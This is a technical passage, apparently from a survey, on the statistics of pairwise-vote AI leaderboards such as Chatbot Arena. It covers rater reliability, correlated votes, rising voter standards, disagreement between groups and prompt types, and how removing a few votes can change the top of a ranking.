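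The order can change if the two raters judge different pairs. Suppose that the true scores of A, B and C are 1.2, 1.0 and 0. The blunt rater judges A against B and A against C, the sharp rater judges B against C, and each pair gets 100 votes. The expected results are:

| Pair | Rater | Votes for the first system |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Blunt | 52 |
| A against C | Blunt | 65 |
| B against C | Sharp | 92 |

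The majority is right for every pair, but B has about 140 wins in total and A only 117, so Bradley–Terry places B about 60 Elo points above A. B scores higher because a rater who could see the difference clearly judged its comparisons with C.

Arena chooses which pairs of systems voters compare, so consistent and inconsistent voters should be spread fairly evenly across systems shown at the same time. An uneven spread is more likely when systems appear in different periods, because the mix of voters may have changed.

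Response times could help show whether a rater is inconsistent because they judge poorly or because the options are close in quality. In the bar experiment, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing found that a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, while the response time revealed a little. Response times for chatbot votes would need to be adjusted for the length of the answers, since reading takes up much of the time.

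### Estimating each rater's reliability

Several models estimate how reliable each rater is at the same time as they estimate the scores. One of the earlier ones is Crowd-BT, from 2013, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe as a model of raters who sometimes reverse their votes. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that system i beats system j, then

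P(rater k chooses i) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 always votes the opposite way. This parameter suits careless or hostile raters, but not raters who miss small differences and notice large ones. A rater with η = 0.8 would choose the worse answer 20% of the time even when the difference was enormous.

Newer models give each rater a slope γ_k instead:

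P(rater k chooses i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k (s_i − s_j)))

The analyst fits the scores and slopes together by maximum likelihood, using this probability in place of the Bradley–Terry one. Votes from raters with steep slopes have more influence on the scores. The analyst must also fix the scale, because doubling all the scores and halving all the slopes leaves every probability unchanged.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to early Arena votes and fixed the scale by making the slopes sum to one. It allowed negative slopes, which identify people who tend to vote against the consensus. When comparing one win with one loss, a model with a single slope for everyone gave the win the higher predicted win probability 75.0% of the time. Using a separate slope for each person raised this to 75.8%. The reported uncertainty was about 0.7 percentage points for each figure, so this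 small gain is not clearly established.

A steep slope means that a rater's votes agree with the overall ranking, not that they are correct. If most voters reward confident writing, a rater who checks facts carefully would get a shallow slope, and the model would give their votes less weight.

Xu and colleagues designed their version for AI judges and required every slope to be positive. They tested it in simulations with judges of unequal quality. When a model did not account for these differences, its 95% intervals narrowed around biased scores as votes accumulated, so they contained the true scores less and less often. Intervals from the model with separate slopes continued to contain the true scores about 95% of the time.

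Ten AI judges then assessed answers from Arena conversations. Giving each judge its own slope in the model raised the correlation between their ranking and one based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. The average interval narrowed from 0.278 to 0.264, but this isn't a clear gain in precision, because the distance between the highest and lowest scores also fell, from 1.93 to 1.31. Relative to that distance, the intervals became wider.

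These methods need many votes from each rater, but Arena's voters are anonymous and most cast only a few. If a person votes only once and picks the system with the higher score, the likelihood keeps rising as their slope increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the slope is infinite. If they pick the other system, the estimate is zero, or minus infinity if the model allows negative slopes.

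Even a regular voter's slope takes many votes to estimate. For systems 87 Elo points apart and a rater with a slope of 1, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 4/√n after n votes, even if the scores are already known. The average identifier in the 2023–24 Arena log has fewer than four votes, and after four the standard error is still about 2, too large to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from one of 1.5. Reducing it to 0.25 takes about 270 votes.

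Liu and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had cast fewer than 50 votes. This left 4,321 votes from 42 people, out of 33,000 votes from 13,000 network addresses. Pulling every slope towards the average would keep more of the data, but most voters would then have almost the same slope, and the result would be close to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Xu and colleagues also assume that every judge has some chance of judging every pair, which is easy to arrange with 18 AI judges but not with visitors who leave after one battle.

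### Several votes from one person

A person's votes may resemble each other even if that person is as sharp as everyone else. Someone who dislikes long answers, for example, will tend to vote against the same systems repeatedly. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by the same person on the same pair of systems. If each person casts m votes, the variance of the total is larger than for independent votes by a factor of

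1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor comes from adding up the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances between one person's votes.

Suppose 100 people each cast ten votes on two evenly matched systems, and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 1.9, so the 1,000 votes give about the same precision as 526 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for the win rate should be ±4.3 percentage points, but the usual formula gives ±3.1. The same problem affects the repeat experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people made 75 repeated judgements. The usual margin for its 68% result is about ±11 points, and a ρ of 0.1 would raise it to ±14.

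When some people vote much more than others, m in the formula has to be averaged over votes instead of people. In Chen and colleagues' data, identifiers had an average of about three votes each on fixed-version systems, but the busiest 1% had more than 50 each. Averaged over votes, m is at least 14. If all of a person's votes concerned the same two systems and ρ were 0.05, the factor would be at least 1.65, compared with 1.1 for an m of three.

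The actual factor is probably smaller, because heavy voters see many different systems and only some of their votes affect any one score. If 40 systems appeared equally often, a person with 70 votes would see each one only three or four times. Bakshi and colleagues' variance ratio of 1.71 for the same log is also a rough upper limit on the effect of repeated votes on single pairs, since it includes every source of extra variation within a pair. The ratio doesn't capture a personal taste that affects someone's votes on one system across many different opponents.

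The correction is simple if the site can recognise returning voters. A bootstrap can resample people instead of votes, keeping each person's votes together. A sandwich standard error can add up each person's deviations from the predictions before squaring the total. Arena's published formula treats every vote as independent. *SciArena* resamples the votes 100 times and doesn't mention grouping them by voter.

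Votes cast around the same time can also be related. When Chen and colleagues estimated the trend in "both are bad" votes, the standard error was 0.07 points a month if they allowed only for similarity among votes on the same pair, and 0.18 if they also allowed for similarity among votes cast in the same week. They didn't make this comparison for leaderboard scores, but grouping votes by person would not remove this kind of dependence.

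### How rising standards affect the scores

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people were becoming harder to please, which is difficult to tell when the AI systems are also changing. They therefore used only systems with fixed versions, excluding 23 names that could refer to a changing system. They then estimated how verdicts changed over time within each pair of systems, so the arrival of better systems could not directly affect the result.

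As the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, the share of decisive votes fell and the share of ties hardly changed. The "both are bad" share rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend. After the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts, it was still 1.57 points a month, though they couldn't check this more strictly because the log doesn't include the prompt text. The trend also remained after they adjusted for changes to the website.

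Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones. Among voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among first votes, it rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a person arrived. Voters were not harsher just after seeing a strong system. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as AI in general improves, but they can't tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more faults.

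The effect on scores depends on how a leaderboard counts these votes. In 2024 the stronger system's share of decisive votes in a pair stayed at about 66.5%, equivalent to a gap of 119 Elo points. But decisive votes fell from roughly 71% to 56% of all votes on an average pair. If every other vote counts as half a win for each side, the apparent gap shrinks from 83 points in January to 65 in August, even though neither system has changed.

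This can distort comparisons between systems tested at different times. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A was compared with a weaker reference system only in January, and B was compared with the same system only in August. With half-wins, A would score 18 points more than B. Arena's systems have many other opponents in common, so the usual error should be much smaller. Chen and colleagues' scores with half-wins correlated at 0.999 with scores based only on decisive votes.

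Using only decisive votes removes this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that old and new votes are comparable. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger system's share during 2024 ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. For a typical pair, a 1.9-point change would move the gap by about 15 Elo points.

A leaderboard can also use fixed systems to measure the drift and correct for it. For each of 18 systems with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that system. Subtracting this change reduced the average trend on the systems' own pairs from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. To use this method, a leaderboard would have to keep showing some old systems after better ones had replaced them.

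## Disagreement between groups of raters and between kinds of prompt

In Case II, Thurstone applied his model of a single judge to a group by treating differences between people as random variation around a shared score. This is reasonable if opinions vary in the same way for every system. If groups of voters want different things, the votes still produce a score for each system with a narrow interval around it, but the ranking can depend on the relative sizes of the groups and on which other systems are included.

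### Two groups of voters

Suppose 60% of voters belong to one group and 40% to another, and each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with its own scores. The first group ranks three systems in the order A, B, C, from best to worst. The second ranks them B, C, A, and prefers B to A more strongly than the first group prefers A to B.

| | First group (60%) | Second group (40%) | All voters |
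|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 1% | 54% |
| A beats C | 96% | 10% | 62% |
| B beats C | 75% | 90% | 81% |

Most voters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, so A comes first if the majority decides each pair. But if all pairs meet equally often, B wins 63% of its battles, A 58% and C 29%. The Bradley–Terry scores put B 25 Elo points ahead of A. They predict that B will win 54% of its battles with A, but it wins only 46%. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the margin of error for B's lead would be about ±18 points, so the interval would exclude zero.

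A third method averages the two groups' own scores, weighted by group size. The first group puts A 382 points above B, and the second puts B 763 points above A, so B leads by 76 points in the weighted average.

The three methods require majorities of different sizes before A overtakes B:

| Method | Leader with a 60–40 split | Share of the first group above which A leads |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in each pair | A | 55% |
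| Average win rate, or Bradley–Terry score | B | 64% |
| Average of the groups' scores | B | 67% |

If the first group grew from 60% to 65% of voters, the Bradley–Terry leader would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

System C is last by all three methods, but its presence determines which system comes first. Without C, only the battles between A and B would remain, and A wins most of those. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* points out that copies of a system can also change the ranking. Adding three exact copies of B would put A first, because most of B's battles would then be against its own copies, and it would win half of those, while A would win 54% of its battles with each copy.

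### What the fitted score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data behind the scores, such as who voted or what they wanted. The paper proves that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry scores rank items by average win rate, whatever the hidden context is. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The result holds because the fit matches each item's predicted wins to its actual wins, and an item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent.

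This order can differ from the order of average utility, where utility means how much each person values an item. The two orders agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. Case V with uncorrelated impressions meets this condition, so Case II gives the order of average utility when differences between people are distributed like the noise in that model. The example above doesn't meet the condition, because the groups disagree far more about A than about C.

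Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority needs this information badly. A chatbot trained on users' votes would learn to leave the grants out, although including them does more good on average. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

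If the context is hidden, there is provably no method that can always recover the order of average utility from pairwise votes alone. Even when a majority votes for the better item in every pair, the fitted scores can still put the items in the wrong order.

Votes can still show signs of hidden context. One of the researchers' methods gives each answer an average score and a spread, using the same formula as Thurstone's Case III. They calculated how much of the total variation came from differences between the answers' average scores. The share was 89% for votes on which answer was more helpful, 77% for votes on which was less harmful, and 53% when they combined the two sets without labels. A low share may mean that the votes reflect different standards, but random noise can also lower it.

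### Recovering the average preference

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how little a strong dislike can count. If 70% of people mildly prefer one option and choose it 73% of the time, while the other 30% detest it and never choose it, the option still wins 51% of the votes and gets the higher fitted score. Stronger dislike among the minority wouldn't change the result, because they already vote against the option every time.

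In one special case, the fitted preference is a weighted average of individual preferences, and people with firm opinions count for less. A person's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they choose the first option. This value is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and 0.09 for someone who chooses the same option 90% of the time.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, selects scores whose order agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. It recovers the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, because the majority in each pair then prefers the option with the higher average. Symmetric here means that a deviation of any given size is equally common in both directions.

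Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each an AI model prompted with a real person's survey answers. With 200,000 simulated votes on pairs of chatbot answers, the standard method disagreed with the average preference on about 13% of pairs and the sign estimator on just under 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from it, but it can fail when the departure is large. In the two-group example, it would put A first, although B has the higher average score. Halving the sign estimator's error also takes about eight times as many votes, compared with four times for ordinary estimates.

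Asking the same person to judge a pair more than once can also separate lasting disagreement from indecision. If A beats B in 54% of votes because every voter is close to undecided, people who judge the pair twice will repeat their choice about 50% of the time. If voters are split into the two camps described above, they will repeat it 88% of the time.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang showed that with one vote per person, even an unlimited number of people may not be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) later proved that the number of votes needed from each person on the same pair and task grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two systems, and that no method can do fundamentally better.

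A simple method, which estimates each person's preference within a permitted range and averages the results, needs far more votes from each person. For someone at the top of the range, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the errors don't cancel out. The number of votes needed from each person then grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ². If the smallest gap, Δ, were a tenth as large, this method would need about 100 times as many votes from each person, while the best methods would need only a fixed number more.

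One of the better methods replaces each person's estimated log-odds with a sum of fractions. If someone chooses A in W of d votes, the estimate is proportional to H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Choosing A four times out of four gives 2.08, whereas the ordinary estimate would be infinite. Another method draws the number of repetitions at random for each person and task. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 votes on average, though some people had to answer many more times.

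Most of Arena's voters cast only a few votes and rarely judge the same task twice, so these results don't fix existing leaderboards. Aiyer and Shao also assume that repeated votes are independent, an assumption that fails if people remember their first answer. Their method infers how much a person cares from how consistently they choose, using the same conversion for everyone. But people also vary in how well they notice differences, so someone who always chooses A might care a great deal or might just be good at telling the options apart.

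### When the top of the list leaves out a minority

Many leaderboard readers try the first few systems and keep the one they like, so they don't need a single winner. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) judges such a shortlist by whether it contains something for every large group.

One paper compares two imaginary populations choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, users are split among ten different rankings, and each user's favourite is a, b or c. The two populations produce the same win rate for every pair, so Bradley–Terry gives both the same ranking, with a, b and c at the top. A shortlist of those three includes every user's favourite in the second population, but for 40% of users in the first it contains only the three models they like least.

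The researchers adapt local stability, a standard from research on electing committees. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single outside model to every model on the list. With three models the limit is 33%, so the shortlist of a, b and c is not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three.

To see whether this happens in practice, they built an artificial population of users from about 140,000 Arena votes. They ranked the 20 highest-scoring models separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then made each simulated user's ranking a random variation on the ranking for one category. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry shortlists of four and five models violated stability. With more variation, only the shortlist of five violated it, and with the most variation, no shortlist did.

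The simulation is weaker evidence than a survey of real people. It treats each category's estimated ranking as exact, so some of the disagreement between its users comes from noise in the votes. It also assumes that each user cares about one kind of prompt, while a real person may want help with both code and recipes.

Haghtalab and colleagues' alternative fills the list in rounds, each time choosing models for users whom the earlier choices served poorly. It kept every shortlist stable in the simulation. The mathematical guarantee is much looser, limiting the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 16/k for a single shortlist of k models. This doesn't constrain the share for a top ten, because 16/10 exceeds 100%. The method also has to choose which pairs each user sees, and it needs more votes from each user as the shortlist gets longer, so it can't be used to reanalyse Arena's existing votes.

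### How much groups of people differ

The best evidence on real groups comes from HUMAINE, whose paid participants in the US and UK reported their age, ethnicity and politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports that, among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

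A model's rank can vary widely with the age of the raters. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, ranked first among older participants in both countries. Older participants also called ties slightly more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

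Some of this movement is chance. Ranks based on part of the votes would shift even if all groups had the same tastes, especially in the middle of the table, where many models have similar scores. But ranks moved only about half as far between political or ethnic groups as between age groups, even though the political and ethnic groups are no larger and their ranks therefore contain at least as much noise. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the shift by age. This comparison is rough, because the statistical model shrinks differences more strongly where it finds little pattern.

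In its account of the first release, Prolific also judged the differences between groups too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. That fairly describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall lead, but it is less true of the places just below, where a reader's age could change which model looks like the best alternative.

People who write in different languages may also disagree. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt and applied a method from voting theory that can recommend a mixture of models instead of a ranking. With all votes pooled, the method recommended only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When set to make the worst result across the four groups as good as possible, it recommended a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The language groups differ in both voters and prompts, so this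 split can't show which of them causes the difference.

### How much rankings change with the prompt

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* tested whether rankings differ between kinds of prompt by more than chance would explain. It gave each model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each of ten prompt tags, such as code, mathematics or creativity, and reported a rank interval for each tag. It used Arena's release of about 140,000 votes and covered ten well-known models.

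The estimated ranks vary a great deal between kinds of prompt. Qwen-Max ranks first for code and tenth for prompts tagged only as "specificity". But a model's 95% interval for a single tag covers, on average, almost seven of the ten possible ranks. These intervals establish the order of two models in about 36% of cases. The share is 52% for code and 27% for problem solving. Each interval is valid only for one model and one tag, so requiring all of them to hold at once would establish the order of even fewer pairs.

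There is less evidence that a particular model's rank changes from one tag to another. The ten models and ten tags allow 450 comparisons of a model's rank under two different tags. Only eight of these have intervals that do not overlap, seven involving Grok-4 and one involving Qwen-Max. This test is strict, so it will miss some real changes, but the count is not corrected for making 450 comparisons.

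Grok-4's specialisation seems real. It ranked first for specificity, with an interval containing only that rank, and between sixth and tenth for problem solving. The contrast was sharper for combinations of tags, which describe actual prompts better than single tags do. Grok-4 ranked last of the ten for complex coding tasks and first for creative ones, with only one rank in each 95% interval. Qwen-Max ranked between first and third for the coding tasks and between fourth and tenth for the creative ones. Some results were stable across tags. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked near the bottom for almost every tag.

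The ranking was also clearer for some prompt lengths than for others. In an older set of votes on five models, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first for prompts of up to about 240 tokens. The intervals widened as prompts became longer, and beyond 1,127 tokens each model could have held any rank. The models may still differ in quality on long prompts, but these votes can't separate them.

Dividing votes among many tasks leaves few for each. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) reduce this problem by assuming that a small number of underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain the scores on all tasks, so votes on one task help to estimate scores on others. In their simulation with 50 models, 50 tasks and five underlying abilities, the method had to estimate about 470 numbers instead of 2,450.

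Their method classes each model, for each task, as in the top ten, outside it, or unresolved. In a simulation that matched the method's assumption exactly, with 16,000 votes (320 per task), it correctly placed a model in one of the first two classes 29% of the time, compared with 8% when fitting each task separately. Its rank intervals still averaged about 37 places wide, out of 50, compared with 45 for separate fits. Li and colleagues report that sharing votes across tasks also gave more informative results on Arena data for 30 models and ten task categories. However, if a model had an unusual strength that the shared abilities didn't capture, the method would tend to pull its score towards the wrong value.

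### An average over a named population

A single ranking can still be useful when people disagree. A company that must buy one system for all its staff has to balance their preferences somehow, and an average does this without assuming that everyone agrees. The same is true of an average over prompts. The average needs to cover the right people and tasks, however. Calling a system "best" is too vague to test unless the claim specifies whose preferences and which kinds of question it covers. For example, more data could confirm or refute the claim that a system is "most preferred by the adults of this country, for these kinds of question".

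The choice of population can matter even when each group's preferences are clear. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three models and two language groups. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, each 80% of the time. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 by the same margin, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Model 1 beats both others if 55% of voters speak English, but if only 45% do, model 3 beats model 1 and no model beats both others.

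Reweighting is the usual way to estimate a target population's preferences when the voters don't represent it. It weights each vote by the voter's group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the voters. Suppose the two groups at the start of this discussion make up 60% and 40% of a site's voters but 70% and 30% of the public. Each vote from the first group then has a weight of 1.17, and each vote from the second has a weight of 0.75. A's average win rate becomes 67% and B's 58%, so A takes first place.

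This correction reduces precision only slightly when the voters resemble the public, but a lot when they don't. If the second group made up 40% of the public and only 5% of voters, each of its votes would have to count eight times. A thousand votes would then give about as much precision as 280 equally weighted ones, and the intervals would be nearly twice as wide. If the group were missing altogether, no weighting could represent it.

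HUMAINE applies its population weights to the groups' score adjustments instead of to their votes, and the two methods can rank models differently. If the public were split 65–35 between the two groups in the example, reweighting the votes would put A first, while averaging the groups' scores would put B first by 19 Elo points. Anyone publishing a leaderboard therefore needs to state both its population and whether it averages votes or scores.

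A leaderboard can correct for differences between groups of voters only if it has information about them. Arena can reweight its votes by the language or topic of the prompt, but it can't correct for voters' age because it lets people vote anonymously.

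## How few votes can change the top of a ranking

A ranking can depend heavily on a few of its votes. Confidence intervals don't show this, because they describe how scores would vary if a leaderboard collected a fresh random set of votes. One way to test for it is to ask how few votes someone could remove to make two systems change places. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to several leaderboards. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to change which system ranked first.

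### The influence of a single vote

Nobody can try every possible set of votes. According to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues therefore adapted a shortcut that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, had developed for economics. It estimates the influence of each vote, meaning the rate at which the scores change as that vote gets more weight. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, for which the formula is

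influence of vote n on the scores = J⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

Here J is the information matrix, with one system's score fixed at zero. The list xₙ has a 1 for the first system in the battle, a −1 for the second and a 0 for every other system. The result yₙ is 1 if the first system won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is its win probability under the fitted scores. A vote therefore has more influence if its result was unexpected and if there is little other information about the two systems. Removing the vote changes the scores by roughly the same amount in the opposite direction.

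To test first place, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the scores and take the leader and its closest rival.
2. Calculate the influence of every vote on the gap between these two, including votes on other pairs.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes. If the leader is still ahead, repeat the test with the next closest rival.

Suppose A and B have never met, but each has had 100 battles with a weaker system, C. B won 91 and A won 90, so B leads A by 20 Elo points. The information from A's battles is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9, so each of A's wins has an influence of 0.1/9 on its score, or about 2 points, and each loss has an influence of −0.9/9, or about −17 points. Removing two of A's losses should therefore raise A by about 35 points and put it 15 points ahead. When we fit the scores again, A leads by 19. Reversing the order by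 removing B's wins instead would take 11 votes, because those wins were expected.

This doesn't mean that A is better. B also lost to C nine times, and removing two of those losses as well would put B back in front by 25 points. The ordinary 95% interval for B's original lead is 20 ± 164 points, which already shows that the order is uncertain.

Each reported reversal is certain because the researchers check it with a full refit in the final step. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes that matter only in combination. Its numbers are therefore upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed for a reversal, and failing to find a reversal doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

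### Results from nine rankings

Huang and colleagues applied the method to seven sets of votes on AI systems and two sets of sports results. They also tested ranks based on confidence intervals, in which a system shares first place if no other system's interval lies entirely above its own. The last column gives the number of votes whose removal changed which systems shared first place under that rule.

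| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share of the total | Removed to change the first-place group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
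| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Removing 29 votes was enough to change which systems were in Chatbot Arena's top three, while removing three could change the top five and removing one could change the top ten. Rankings from AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from people.

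Two votes decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In each vote, one of these versions lost to a much weaker system, either Vicuna-13B or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Broderick told MIT News that the voters might have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

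The method selects votes with surprising results, which will tend to look like mistakes even if mistakes are rare. The selected votes therefore aren't evidence that mistakes are common. The method also doesn't use the text of the answers, so another loss to the same weak system would have had exactly the same influence.

### Why MT-bench was sturdier

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was harder to overturn because the benchmark used expert judges and questions designed to separate strong systems from weak ones. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six systems, and its leader, GPT-4, may have been further ahead of its rivals.

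In the researchers' own results, the leader was much harder to change when its closest rival was further behind. When they deleted every Chatbot Arena battle involving the second-placed system, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. When they deleted the battles of the second- to fifth-placed systems, it took 63. The voters and the kinds of prompt were much the same in all three cases.

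The percentages also make rankings from small data sets look more secure than rankings from large ones. Removing six matches would change the leader of the tennis ranking, yet its percentage is among the highest in the table. On a long leaderboard, most votes involve neither of the top two systems, so the percentage is tiny. All the votes that Huang and colleagues removed from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the systems that changed places.

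In Arena's mid-November 2026 table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and led Gemini 4 Argon by four points. If Carbon's opponents were about as strong as Carbon, removing roughly 50 of its wins would erase that lead. That is about 1.2% of Carbon's votes and 0.0005% of the nine million votes on the whole leaderboard. Erasing Carbon's 19-point lead over the fourth-placed system would mean removing about 220 wins, or 5% of its votes.

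### Near-ties and established leads

A few well-chosen votes can reverse any near-tie, so the result for Chatbot Arena adds little to what an interval for the gap would show. The influences themselves can be used to prove this. If we square the influence of every vote on a score gap and add up the squares, we get the square of the gap's sandwich standard error. Suppose the influences of k votes add up to the whole gap. Their squares must then add up to at least the gap squared divided by k, which means that

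gap ≤ √k × standard error

Under the linear approximation, the gap is at most about 1.4 standard errors if removing two votes reverses the order, and about 1.7 if it takes three. Either gap is too small for an ordinary 95% interval to exclude zero, so the two GPT-4 versions were statistically tied even with all votes included.

The actual gap was probably much smaller. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the votes, and the Chatbot Arena leader kept its place in 77 of them. Removing a random 1% typically shifts a score gap by a tenth of a standard error. If the leader always lost its place to the second-ranked model, a 23% chance of reversal implies a gap of about 0.07 standard errors.

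On every other leaderboard, the leader stayed first in all 100 random removals. This is a weak test, because a model leading by a quarter of a standard error would stay first more than 99% of the time.

The method is more informative when the interval is narrow and excludes zero. Suppose A wins 51% of its battles with B, and we remove only A's wins:

| Votes between A and B | A's lead in standard errors | Votes to remove | Share |
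|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 21 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 201 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20,001 | 2% |

With a million votes, chance can't explain A's lead, yet removing the same 2% would still reverse it. Broderick and colleagues proved that this holds for a wide class of statistical methods. More data shrinks the standard error, but the effect of removing a fixed share of the most influential data approaches a level above zero. This can happen even when the model is correct and the data contain no errors.

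Their economic examples include both statistically insignificant and significant estimates. In a study of small loans in Mexico, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars with a standard error of 5.88, which is too imprecise to establish its sign. Removing one household out of about 16,500 made the estimate positive. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some statistically significant effects.

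Huang and colleagues' clearest candidate for the second kind is WebDev Arena. One system there ranked first alone, with an interval above all the others, until the researchers removed 160 votes. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing 18 votes reversed the top two scores, since that reversal would already have stopped the leader from ranking first alone. At the least, 160 can't be the smallest number of votes needed to change the leader's rank.

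Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to apply to a slightly different population, rather than discarding it. That is reasonable for a leaderboard when the lead is statistically clear but small. Real changes in the audience would never remove only A's wins, but a fall in A's win rate from 51% to 50% would have the same effect on the order. A shift of that size is plausible, given how much preferences vary with voters' ages and the kinds of prompt they write.

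Huang and colleagues recommend that leaderboard operators ask voters how confident they are, use prompts that separate systems more clearly and have people check the quality of votes. The small repeat test described earlier gives some support for the first idea, because people were more likely to repeat a choice if they had called one answer "much better". None of these measures would separate two systems that are equally good.

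### Careless votes

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* by giving random labels to some votes in the same public Chatbot Arena set. They followed three systems. With 10% of the votes random, the system ranked 21st kept its rank, the one ranked 36th fell five places and the one ranked 39th rose five. With 1% random, only the 36th-ranked system moved, by two places.

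These moves in rank reflect small changes in score. For closely matched systems, replacing a random tenth of the votes typically shifts a score by a little under half a standard error, which is well within the published margin. Scores in the middle of a long list are so close together that a small shift can move a system past several others.

Careless votes spread evenly over all systems also shrink the gaps between ratings. With 10% of votes random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and the gap falls from 70 Elo points to 63. More votes would not restore the missing points, but the better system would still come first.

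No one knows what share of votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues note that no study had measured how ordinary visitors behave, and that a careless vote often looks the same as an honest disagreement. They asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but they agreed little on any of the five qualities, which included reasoning and writing style. Discarding votes because other people disagreed with them would therefore remove many sincere ones from a leaderboard.

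The researchers suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the systems with other people's instead, because people agree more about systems than about single answers. This would work only for people who vote often, but most Arena visitors vote only a few times.

### Insincere votes

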